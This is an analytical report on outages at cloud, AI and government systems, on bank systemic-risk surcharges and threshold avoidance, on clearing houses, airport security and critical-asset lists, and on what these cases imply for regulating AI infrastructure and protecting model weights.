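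Some main services returned within days, but many took weeks. The worst loss was a shared drive that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files. It had no backup elsewhere, so the files were lost. A second copy in another city would have prevented nearly all the harm from losing the drive, whereas AWS's customers in the UAE had copies in other buildings and still lost service.

### Software that every site shares

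The AWS outage in Northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 did no physical damage. Amazon's post-incident summary traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address system. One program drew up plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, applied them.

One of the three copies fell behind and applied an old plan over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up, which left the address record empty. The programs couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to. DynamoDB was back in under three hours. Virtual machines already running mostly stayed up, but customers could not reliably start new ones for about 14 hours because the system that assigns machines had lost track of its servers and had to work through a large backlog.

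Amazon had put the three copies in separate zones so that one failure wouldn't stop them all, but the fault arose from how the copies interacted. An inspector who checked each building would have found nothing wrong. The search company Perplexity went down during the outage, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 spread widely because the company's network carries traffic between millions of websites and their visitors. According to Cloudflare, the failure began with a change to database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that helps the network recognise automated traffic. Cloudflare sent the file to its machines worldwide, and their software crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit.

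At first the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing after about three hours, and everything worked again in under six. During the outage, many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude. Their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are rivals with separate models, but a customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

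On the day of Cloudflare's outage, EU financial supervisors published their first list of critical third parties, which did not include Cloudflare. A supplier can therefore stop a large part of the internet without meeting one sector's criteria for being critical. The omission doesn't prove that the supervisors chose badly, since their test concerns financial firms and Cloudflare serves customers of all kinds.

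### When data centres left the grid together

An incident on 10 July 2024 shows that data centres can endanger the infrastructure they depend on. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, reviewed the incident. A lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line. Voltage in the area dipped six times in less than a minute and a half.

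Backup systems at many data centres count such dips. After three within a minute, a common setting moves the site to its own power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once. Generators were suddenly producing too much, so frequency and voltage rose. Grid operators brought both under control without blackouts, and the data centres took hours to return to grid power.

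Each data centre's protection worked as its owner intended, and users probably noticed nothing. But because many sites had similar settings, they all disconnected at the same time and moved the problem to the grid. The data centres would have met a rule that required only that they stay in service, and such a rule might even have encouraged more sites to disconnect early. With larger sites, or a grid already under strain, the same response could cause a blackout that reached hospitals and homes.

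### Outages at AI developers

OpenAI's report on its outage of 11 December 2024 describes a similar chain of events inside one company. Engineers installed new monitoring software across the clusters that run OpenAI's services. On large clusters, the software sent so many requests that it overwhelmed the control system, and engineers needed that system to remove the software. Stored copies of DNS records kept services running for a while, which hid the fault until the software had spread. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of the company's AI servers from the network.

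In both outages, ordinary software around the model failed. No building was lost, and the models were intact. The same was true when a fault in shared networking servers took down Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in November 2026.

There is much less evidence on what users did. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all failed. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two, though neither company confirmed it. If so, this was a small example of the problem with users switching all at once. Most public accounts describe people waiting, complaining or trying a rival chatbot. They include little about whether a hospital or emergency service had a tested backup and used it, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

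### Six days in November 2026

Seven major American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. Many people, including Senator Mark Warner, blamed a rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report, presents this explanation as fact. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* cites three unnamed sources who said that bank executives and officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress the same in closed briefings.

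The published causes support this for one outage, leave it open for others and contradict it for the largest disruption to travel.

The clearest case is the NSA's classified internal network, which went offline on 17 November. The agency called it "routine maintenance", but CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that staff had been patching PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and that some systems didn't come back up afterwards. The network was running again by the next day, but the agency kept staggering staff arrivals because it feared the network couldn't handle everyone signing in at once. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that no other outage in the series had an explicit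 public link to AI.

JPMorgan Chase's outage on 16 November may be another example. An FBI official cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* traced it to software the bank had released that morning, but the bank hasn't said whether the release fixed a security flaw. Transactions were normal again by the evening. Customers of other banks also had trouble, because a payment between banks needs both to be working. The payment network Zelle was fully operational, but many of its users had to wait for transfers involving Chase.

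Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and disrupted email, Teams and other services for nearly 24 hours. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the cause was a fix made in July to the software on Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass traffic to its services. The fix made processes on a server block one another under heavy load. The fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines.

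Then Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also handled email, as they were designed to do when another gateway had trouble. This happened just as American demand reached its daily peak, with about 14 percent of the gateway's capacity already out of service. When servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their connections to healthy servers, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers had to restart each one twice, once to revive it and once to apply the repair.

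Microsoft had rolled out the faulty change gradually, and it had run worldwide for over three months without trouble, so two more weeks of testing in the same laboratory probably wouldn't have caught it. Microsoft has not said that the change was a security patch, and it ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. The outage is better evidence about rerouting. Interdiction models assume that operators move demand perfectly to whatever still works, but here moving demand spread the failure. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism for containing failures also failed, and that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones.

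An outage grounded flights across the United States on 13 November while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was replacing old copper connections with fibre. Its contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and did not know that the fibre line had a defect. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), the work sent a flood of traffic through the backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Enough radio and radar kept working for about 3,500 aircraft to land safely.

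The FAA let flights resume in under five hours, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 over three days. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. On 2 December, the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation.

Technicians had already tried and failed to install the same router on 21 October, which was a warning. Nobody outside the project would have heard of that attempt if the second one had gone well, and a rule that requires reports only of serious incidents would not have revealed it. There was also an earlier warning about backups in September 2025, when two cut cables stopped flights at Dallas. The FAA said that L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

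The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Clayton himself told a House committee there was no sign so far that the outages were related. That is consistent with his account of the NSA's failure. Heavy patching may have made outages more common that month without causing each one, but nobody has published a normal outage rate for comparison.

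### Did patching deadlines cause outages?

The PHP2Shell flaws behind the NSA's outage let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Researchers found them with the help of AI, and PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October. CISA and the NSA told organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline.

Many organisations chose to take services offline. More than 30 British government services were still down the next day, according to Business Standard's *Governments, firms rush to patch PHP flaws as cyberattacks surge globally* (2026). Japanese banks and airlines and Finland's government also suspended services. *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the head of Finland's state IT provider warned that restoring services could take days or weeks because the systems needed careful testing. No American deadline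 applied to these organisations, which accepted an outage to avoid a possible intrusion.

In the United States, CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that ranks flaws by four factors: whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. Federal agencies must fix flaws with the most dangerous combination of these factors within three days. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). On 26 October, CISA gave civilian agencies until 29 October to fix the PHP flaws, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*.

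SC Media's *Why CISA's 3-day patching mandate misses the point* had warned in June that rushed patches would bring "catastrophic outages and cascading failures". The article also promotes a technique for blocking attacks before a patch exists, so its author may have an interest in making patching look hopeless. But the concern is reasonable, because government systems often contain old software that a patch can break.

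None of the published causes of the November outages shows that the deadline was responsible. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) doesn't bind private companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan. It does bind the FAA, but the FAA was installing a router. It also excludes national security systems, and the NSA's network failed almost four weeks after the PHP fix came out, which doesn't fit well with a rush to patch within three days. The NSA may have had an undisclosed internal deadline.

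In July a Microsoft director also advised customers to delay Windows updates by less than three days, because attackers can use AI to exploit a published flaw within hours, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). A company that followed this advice would face the same trade-off as a federal agency, even without a legal requirement to patch quickly.

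The directive could even reduce the number of rushed patches. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA found that only 1 percent of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. One agency is a small sample, and one urgent patch to widely used software can do more damage than many minor ones. Still, an agency that used to rush every patch would have more time to test.

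Waiting is also risky. The median time to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using was 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures that CyberScoop also cites. Cloudflare saw attempted PHP2Shell attacks rise from thousands to millions within about a day. Confirmed break-ins were far fewer. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, describes one campaign that took control of 24 firewalls, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government. There may be few confirmed break-ins because the flaws are hard to exploit, because people patched quickly or because victims haven't noticed. Of these explanations, only quick patching would show that the shutdowns were worth it.

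To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a rushed patch causes an outage 2 percent of the time and a fully tested one 0.5 percent, while two weeks of testing adds a 1 percent chance of an intrusion. Rushing adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of an outage and removes 1 point from the chance of an intrusion. Rushing is worthwhile if an intrusion would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as an outage, which is easily true of a store of model weights but may not be of a system that dispatches ambulances.

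A shared deadline also concentrates outages, a risk that no single organisation sees. If 1,000 organisations all rush the patch in the example, there will be about 20 outages within the same three days, compared with about five over two weeks or more if they test first and finish at different times. If a hospital's provider fails during the rush, its backup provider may be restarting servers too. Staggering the deadline within each sector, so that a service and its backup never patch on the same day, would avoid some of this overlap but leave the second group exposed for longer.

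Two earlier cases show that rushed protection can itself cause outages. Menn recounts in *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage* that a faulty update from the security company crashed more than 8 million Windows machines in July 2024, closing emergency call centres and disrupting hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike admitted that it hadn't tested the update on a wide range of machines or tried it on a small group of customers first. The company wanted to respond quickly to new threats and was under no government deadline. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers caused another outage while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, but engineers ended it after about 25 minutes by reversing the change.

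The better test of deadlines is still to come, because civilian agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet all the directive's timelines, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). On the same day, FedRAMP (2026) will make matching rules mandatory for the cloud services that federal agencies use. Many private customers also use those services, so a patch that goes wrong could interrupt far more than government work.

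### The cases compared

| Incident | Node that failed | Time to recover | Would a designation rule have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia grid, July 2024 | The same protective setting at many sites | Hours | No; federal grid rules bound utilities, not data centres |
| Daejeon fire, September 2025 | One building with the only copy of some files | Days to months | No; Korea's rules on spreading out systems covered private operators |
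| AWS Virginia, October 2025 | An address record that a whole region used | About 14 hours | In Europe, under NIS2; no binding US duty to keep running |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file sent to the whole network | Under 6 hours | In Europe, under NIS2, but not as a critical third party |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Two of three zones, and a site in a second region | Prolonged | EU financial supervisors oversee AWS, but can't protect its Gulf sites |
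| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Gateway servers | Nearly 24 hours | In Europe, under NIS2 and DORA |
| FAA, November 2026 | A router, then the network around it | Under 5 hours; days for airlines | Yes; transport is a designated US sector |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | The bank's internal systems | Less than a day | Yes; finance is a designated US sector |
| NSA, November 2026 | Patched servers that didn't restart | About a day | Outside CISA's patching directive |

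Coverage didn't prevent the failures at the FAA and JPMorgan, but this is weak evidence about whether designation works, because no incident can show whether they would have failed more often or recovered more slowly without it. America's planned reporting rule would probably miss most of the incidents in the table, because the law behind it concerns events that jeopardise systems "without lawful authority", which doesn't describe an operator's own mistake.

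The most common pattern is dependence on an upstream supplier. The FAA relied on a contractor's router, rival AI developers relied on Cloudflare, and hospitals in a designated sector relied on CrowdStrike. All three dependences already existed, so these incidents don't show risk moving. WilmerHale advises data centre owners to look for redundant systems that share a supplier, a substation or a control path. An owner can do this at its own site, but would struggle to trace the same links through its customers' other suppliers.

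The AWS, Microsoft and Daejeon outages also show how much harm one failure can do when many services are concentrated in one provider or site. Customers chose these providers for price and convenience, and South Korea's government chose to put its systems together, so the outages aren't evidence that any rule caused the concentration. The sample exaggerates the harm from concentration, because a failure at a small host that left one hospital without its records would rarely make the news, even if a hundred such failures did more harm in total.

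None of the incidents is evidence of displacement. The intruders who used PHP2Shell to take over firewalls may have chosen these devices because owners forget that they run PHP, but no one has shown that the intruders tried better-protected targets first. The incidents don't show threshold avoidance either, but outages are a poor source of evidence for it.

The clearest example of a change in the type of harm came in October 2026, when governments took their own websites down to keep intruders out. CrowdStrike's update and the NSA's patch are also examples, because both were meant to prevent intrusions but caused outages instead.

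In the Virginia grid event, data centres protected themselves in a way that moved the danger to the grid they all share. This doesn't fit any of the five categories well, because no attacker switched targets and no company was avoiding a rule. A regulator who wanted to identify this risk would have to ask each operator how its site affects the grid when it protects itself, as well as how long the site can keep running.

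## What studies of banks, clearing houses and airports show

Outages can't show what would have happened under a different rule, and nobody yet has the records to compare AI companies covered by such a rule with those that aren't. Such records exist for banks, because regulators have imposed extra requirements on the largest ones for more than a decade. Researchers have also studied airport security and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a financial trade.

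### How regulators score the largest banks

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, raised capital requirements for global systemically important banks (GSIBs), whose failure could do serious damage worldwide.

The amount depends on a score, which *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) explains. Regulators use twelve indicators, such as payments, derivatives and loans to other financial firms. For each one, they divide the bank's figure by the total for the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. They group the indicators into five categories, such as size and substitutability, and average the five results. A bank with 2 percent of the total on every indicator would score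 200.

A bank that scores 130 or more is a GSIB and must meet a capital surcharge, which starts at 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises with every additional 100 points, reaching 3.5 percent at 530. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $5 billion of capital if its score rose from 229 to 230.

Because the score measures shares, it can show importance moving between banks but not whether the total has grown. If every large bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change. Between 2013 and 2021 the large banks' total exposures grew by 48.5 percent, and the assets they held in custody for others more than doubled. Regulators who scored AI providers by market share would also miss growth in the total.

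### Whether the banks became safer

The surcharge is meant to help a large bank survive losses and to give it a reason to become less important. The evidence is better for the first aim.

The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) is the broadest study. The Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, compared four groups of banks before and after the start of 2012: global systemically important banks (GSIBs), banks important to a single country, banks that faced only some of the new requirements, and the rest. This difference-in-differences method tests whether the designated banks changed more than the others over the same years.

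Average risk-weighted capital rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to about 16 percent in 2018 in the first three groups, and by less in the fourth. The estimated chance of default fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at GSIBs but stayed near 0.9 percent at nationally important banks and in the comparison group. The Board also looked at how much capital banks would probably lack in a future crisis, relative to the size of the economy. This shortfall generally fell at GSIBs after the reforms and stayed roughly flat at other banks, which suggests that the risk didn't simply move from one group to the other.

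However, most of the differences in capital and default risk were not statistically significant. Other new rules raised capital at all kinds of banks in the same years, so the comparison group doesn't show what would have happened without reform. The "before" period also includes the financial crisis, which makes later years look better by comparison. The Board accepts that it can't tell whether designation had little effect or the data were too noisy to show one. The Board also helped develop the reforms it was evaluating, although six outside academics advised on the methods.

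It would take many decades of counting actual failures to tell a default risk of 0.9 percent a year from one of 0.6 percent. With 30 banks, the higher rate implies about one failure every four years, and the lower rate implies one every five or six.

Migueis and Peirce, of the US Federal Reserve, tested the second aim by following 40 banks from 2013 to 2021 to see whether those close to a higher surcharge grew more slowly. These banks' scores grew an estimated 0.9 percentage points more slowly in a year, but the standard error was almost twice that, so the true effect could easily be zero. A few indicators slowed, but none significantly in both versions of the test. With so many indicators, one or two would probably stand out by chance.

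An average could also hide differences in how banks responded. The Financial Stability Board cites research by Goel and colleagues finding that less profitable GSIBs lowered their scores while more profitable ones kept growing. A bank that can easily meet the surcharge may do so rather than lower its score.

### Trimming the score in December

Banks can lower their scores more easily by cutting some business in December and resuming it in January, because most countries calculate the scores from year-end figures.

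*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro-area banks from 2014 to 2017. Of these, 22 had to report figures for the official scoring, and eight of the 22 were GSIBs. Reporting banks cut their scores by about 3 points at year-end, and GSIBs cut theirs by a further 8. The surcharge rises in steps 100 points apart, so if scores were spread evenly, an 11-point cut would lower it for only about one GSIB in nine. But the cuts were larger at banks near a step, where a cut is most likely to lower the surcharge.

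The sample is small, with only eight global systemically important banks, and the data begin after the Basel Committee had announced the rules. Some bank taxes also use year-end figures, which gives banks another reason to shrink in December.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks that accounted for 97 percent of the world's privately traded derivatives. Before the capital surcharge on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) took effect in 2016, banks near a threshold where the surcharge rises behaved much like banks far from one. Afterwards, those near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The paper attributes about half of the year-end drop to the scoring system. That half has a face value of around €30 trillion, or 5 percent of the world total, though the sums at risk are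 far smaller. The evidence for repos, a form of short-term borrowing, was weaker.

Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end cuts lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020 and allowed three of them to avoid designation altogether.

The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* uses US data from 2018 to 2023 to dispute that American GSIBs do this systematically. The Forum represents those banks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But both findings could be right, because Behn and colleagues note that the United States already uses averages for some figures, so banks there have less to gain from a cut on one date.

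This kind of threshold avoidance leaves the risk in place for most of the year and may add a little more. When several of the largest banks pull back at once, their customers find it harder to trade, and a shock in the last week of December could do more damage. The Basel Committee consulted on remedies in March 2024.

### Where the lending went

If designated banks lend less, the loans may disappear or move to other lenders. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), in *GSIB surcharges and bank lending*, studied this using confidential supervisory data on American corporate loans. Banks with higher surcharges cut their lending commitments relative to other banks, but companies switched to other banks, so their total borrowing didn't fall. The surcharged banks also lowered their estimates of how risky their borrowers were, which can reduce the capital a bank must hold and so may have offset part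 of the surcharge on paper.

Behn and Schramm (2020), in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, studied syndicated loans, which several lenders make together. They found no effect on the overall supply of credit, but the designated banks' loans became substantially less risky.

Designation did hurt some bank customers. *GSIB status and corporate lending* uses a leak in which the Financial Times published a partly accurate list of global systemically important banks (GSIBs). Designation cut syndicated lending to risky companies by 8 percent, and those companies' assets, investment and sales grew more slowly than those of similar companies that borrowed from other banks. The study covers only the short run, and risky borrowers would find it hardest to switch banks. It attributes the cut to stricter supervision rather than to the capital surcharge. This matters for AI because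 supervision is the part of bank designation most like a security regime.

Whether the lending was safer after it moved depends on who took it over. A smaller bank isn't subject to the surcharge, but its failure would do less damage. The Financial Stability Board found that systemically important banks lost market share at home, mostly between 2012 and 2015, although those in Europe gained some. Designation may have reduced concentration to that extent.

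The evidence on lenders outside banking, such as investment funds, is more worrying. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, used a register of American syndicated loans and unexpected features of the new capital rules. Banks with less capital kept smaller shares of their loans, and non-banks took up the difference. In the 2008 crisis, loans held by non-banks with fragile funding were less likely to be renewed, and the prices of those loans swung more. This shows how such lenders behave under stress, but the loans predate the new rules, and those that moved to non-banks later might have fared better.

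Something similar happened in March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets and some non-banks spread the stress. The Board says the shift to non-banks could make the system more stable, by giving borrowers more sources of funding, or less stable, but its evaluation did not establish which. Even in an industry with excellent data, nobody seems to have compared the risk that left the designated banks with the risk that arrived elsewhere.

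### Staying below a size limit

American law gives a simpler test of threshold avoidance. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 added requirements for banks above certain asset thresholds, including $10 billion and $50 billion. Those at $50 billion included stress tests and a yearly plan for the bank's own orderly failure, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says a simple size limit is transparent and objective but can create a "cliff", where a little growth brings many new duties at once.

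Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates. Stock market reactions also suggested that investors expected the rules to cost larger banks more than those banks would gain. This comparison can't fully separate the law's effect from other differences between mid-sized banks and the rest.

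Staying small differs from trimming a score in December because a bank that stays below $50 billion would do less damage if it failed. This kind of avoidance can therefore reduce risk, but some borrowers pay more or have to look elsewhere.

Crowding below a limit also indicates how much the rules cost, since banks would not give up profitable growth to avoid a cheap requirement. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used this crowding to estimate the cost of the Dodd–Frank rules, which it found to be substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. The method depends on a model of how banks choose their size. A regulator of data centres could do something similar by counting the sites built just under a limit, to check what operators say compliance costs.

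In 2019 regulators replaced the single $50 billion category with four, so that duties increased in smaller steps as banks grew. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that banks clustered less below the limits after the change. The data run from 2016 to 2023 and include the pandemic, when a surge in deposits may have pushed some banks over a limit regardless of the rule change. The result is still plausible, and it is evidence against rules such as Britain's planned limits for data centres, under which all the duties begin at one capacity.

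### When a clearing house adds to risk

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks often traded derivatives directly with one another, and each bore the risk that the other would fail. After the crisis, governments required banks to put many standard derivatives through clearing houses. A clearing house takes over both sides of each trade, so each bank deals with it instead of with the other bank.

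A clearing house can remove a lot of risk. Suppose bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, all on the same kind of derivative. Each bank could lose 100 if its debtor failed. A clearing house cancels each bank's debts against its claims, so nobody is exposed.

But a clearing house can also increase exposure by separating debts that used to cancel out. Suppose A owes B 100 on credit derivatives and B owes A 100 on interest-rate derivatives. The two debts cancel out. If only the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, B has a claim of 100 on the clearing house and A has a claim of 100 on B. Their combined exposure has risen from zero to 200.

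Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the second effect outweighs the first. In the basic version of their model, N banks trade K kinds of derivatives, which are equally risky and independent of one another. Moving one kind to a clearing house raises the average exposure if

K > N<sup>2</sup> / (4(N − 1))

With ten banks, the right-hand side is about 2.8, so clearing one kind of derivative increases exposure if the banks trade three or more kinds. The table shows the model's results for ten banks that trade six kinds.

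| Arrangement | Average exposure (no clearing = 100) |
|---|---|
| No clearing house | 100 |
| One kind cleared | 105 |
| All six kinds cleared, each in a separate clearing house | 82 |
| All six kinds cleared in one clearing house | 33 |

The single clearing house looks best by a wide margin, but it is also the only arrangement in which one failure would hit all ten banks on all their trades. The model measures average exposure, so it doesn't count that danger separately.

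Clearing houses also can't handle contracts that aren't standard enough. Duffie pointed out that these included most of the credit derivatives sold by AIG, an insurer that the US government rescued in 2008 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2009).

Later data show how concentrated the system has become. The Financial Stability Board's evaluation describes a survey of 26 clearing houses with 306 member firms between them. The 11 largest contributors each belonged to between 16 and 25 clearing houses, so one large bank's default could hit most of the system at once. Of the 26 clearing houses, 22 were exposed to at least ten global systemically important banks. The Board says that clearing has made the market less complex and potentially less prone to contagion, but that the soundness of clearing houses now matters more. These data describe connections and can't show whether total exposure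 rose or fell, so they don't test Duffie and Zhu's condition.

### Metal detectors and hijackers

Airports may be a better guide to displacement than banks, because attackers try to get round a defence, while banks try to reduce the cost of a rule. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a 1978 study by William Landes, which found far fewer hijackings in the three years after screening began.

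Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied whether policies against one type of terrorist attack affected other types. Using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988, they modeled each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, then tested whether the pattern shifted when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, rose. The University of Alabama, where Enders worked, describes the substitution as one for one.

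The researchers counted attacks, not victims, so even one-for-one substitution might reduce harm. If ten hijackings of planes with 100 passengers each gave way to ten kidnappings of one person each, the number of attacks would stay the same while hostages fell from 1,000 to 10. The study also covers a period with many other changes in terrorism and policy, whose effects a model of quarterly counts can only partly separate.

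CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* reports an analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies. More airport security was associated with a statistically significant increase of about 6.8 non-hijacking attacks per period. But four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably counted many of the same attacks and provide much less evidence than five independent studies would. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review of counter-terrorism measures reports almost no high-quality evaluations.

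Other work suggests that the response to security measures depends on the attacker. *Testing a rational choice model* examined the timing of hijacking attempts and found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. These measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings, such as those for escape or ransom, but did not significantly reduce hijackings by terrorists.

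Displacement isn't inevitable. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite many crime studies in which protecting one target also reduced crime at others, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security in the United States after the attacks of September 2001 displaced terrorism to American targets abroad, and found no support for this. Those years also brought wars, arrests and better protection for Americans abroad, so the result is better evidence about the whole response than about guards and barriers at home.

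### What carries over to AI

The finding that GSIBs became sturdier is weak evidence that security standards would protect model weights. Capital protects a bank against losses from any cause and a regulator can measure it, whereas a security measure protects against particular kinds of attack, and nobody knows how well it works until someone tries to get past it. The closest equivalent to capital in AI is probably spare computing capacity, which helps users whether a provider fails because of a fire, a bad update or an attack. A regulator could measure this capacity and require more of it from the providers with the most users.

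The fall in designated banks' market share is no reason to expect the same in AI, where designation could increase concentration. The surcharge rises with a bank's importance, so it gives the largest banks a reason to shrink. Security duties could instead favour the largest companies, because much of their cost is fixed. A programme that costs $10 million a year takes 10 percent of revenue at a company with revenue of $100 million and 0.1 percent at one with revenue of $10 billion.

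AI companies could find such rules easier to avoid. To shrink permanently, a bank has to sell loans or wait for them to be repaid, which can take months or years. A cloud company can move some computing work to another site within hours, if that site has the right chips, data and network links. A rule that measured each site on 31 December would invite the same year-end trimming as the GSIB score. Average use over the year would better indicate how many people an outage would affect. For stores of model weights, regulators should look at the worst day, because a thief could steal the weights on any day a poorly guarded site holds a copy.

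Large training runs are harder to move, and a site's power supply is even harder to change. Companies trying to avoid a rule on site size would mostly do so when designing the site, so the evidence would appear first in planning applications.

The clearing-house example is a looser parallel, but moving only part of a system could also be dangerous in AI. Suppose two hosting companies each run several services and act as each other's backup. If a rule moved one of those services to a large designated host, both companies might cut the spare capacity they had shared, leaving their remaining services with less backup. A regulator would need to check what the arrangement protected before breaking it up.

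Banking researchers could follow loans from one lender to another because supervisors already kept detailed records of both. AI regulators would have to start recording who runs which services, and where, before a rule took effect. Otherwise researchers could not trace where those services had moved, even with a good study ten years later.

The hijacking studies suggest that better security would stop many opportunists, but determined groups may look for another way in. The most feared thieves of model weights are foreign intelligence services, which are more like the determined groups. They are also few and secretive, so researchers are unlikely ever to have twenty years of quarterly counts of their attacks to analyse.

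It would also be risky for a government to wait for such evidence. Regulators who find too much risk among non-banks can tighten the rules for them, and governments can rescue a failing lender, but no later rule can recover stolen model weights. It would therefore be safer to secure every site that holds a copy before a new standard makes the best-known site harder to steal from.

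## What audits of infrastructure lists and grid security standards show

Much of the public evidence on American infrastructure comes from auditors. They have asked what is on a list of critical assets, who uses the list, and whether companies follow the rules, which are simpler questions than the banking researchers asked.

### How 160 assets became 77,069

In summer 2003 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) picked 160 assets whose loss could kill many people or do catastrophic economic damage. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) reports that the department expanded the list to 1,849 assets after Congress pressed for a prioritised one, then asked the states for more. The total reached 28,368 by February 2004 and 77,069 by January 2006.

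The entries included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, the Mule Day Parade and a beach at the end of a street. States submitted these in response to a 2003 request that gave them very little guidance. A second request in 2004 had more detailed criteria, but the department encouraged states to send anything they thought important and added all of it to the database. Of the 3,773 shopping malls listed, only 399 met the department's size criterion of a million square feet.

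The totals reflected how states reported more than they reflected risk. Indiana had 8,591 assets in the database, about 50% more than New York. An official using the database to find the country's critical computer systems would have looked first in New Mexico, which had 553 of the 757 information technology assets.

Officials defended the list's breadth, saying they wanted to include any possible target so that they could match it against threat intelligence, and that they planned to filter the entries later. The list still had gaps. Florida left out its schools, although they serve as storm shelters, and state officials worried that they had reported too little. Only 11,018 entries were marked as nationally significant, while 32,631 were marked as not nationally significant.

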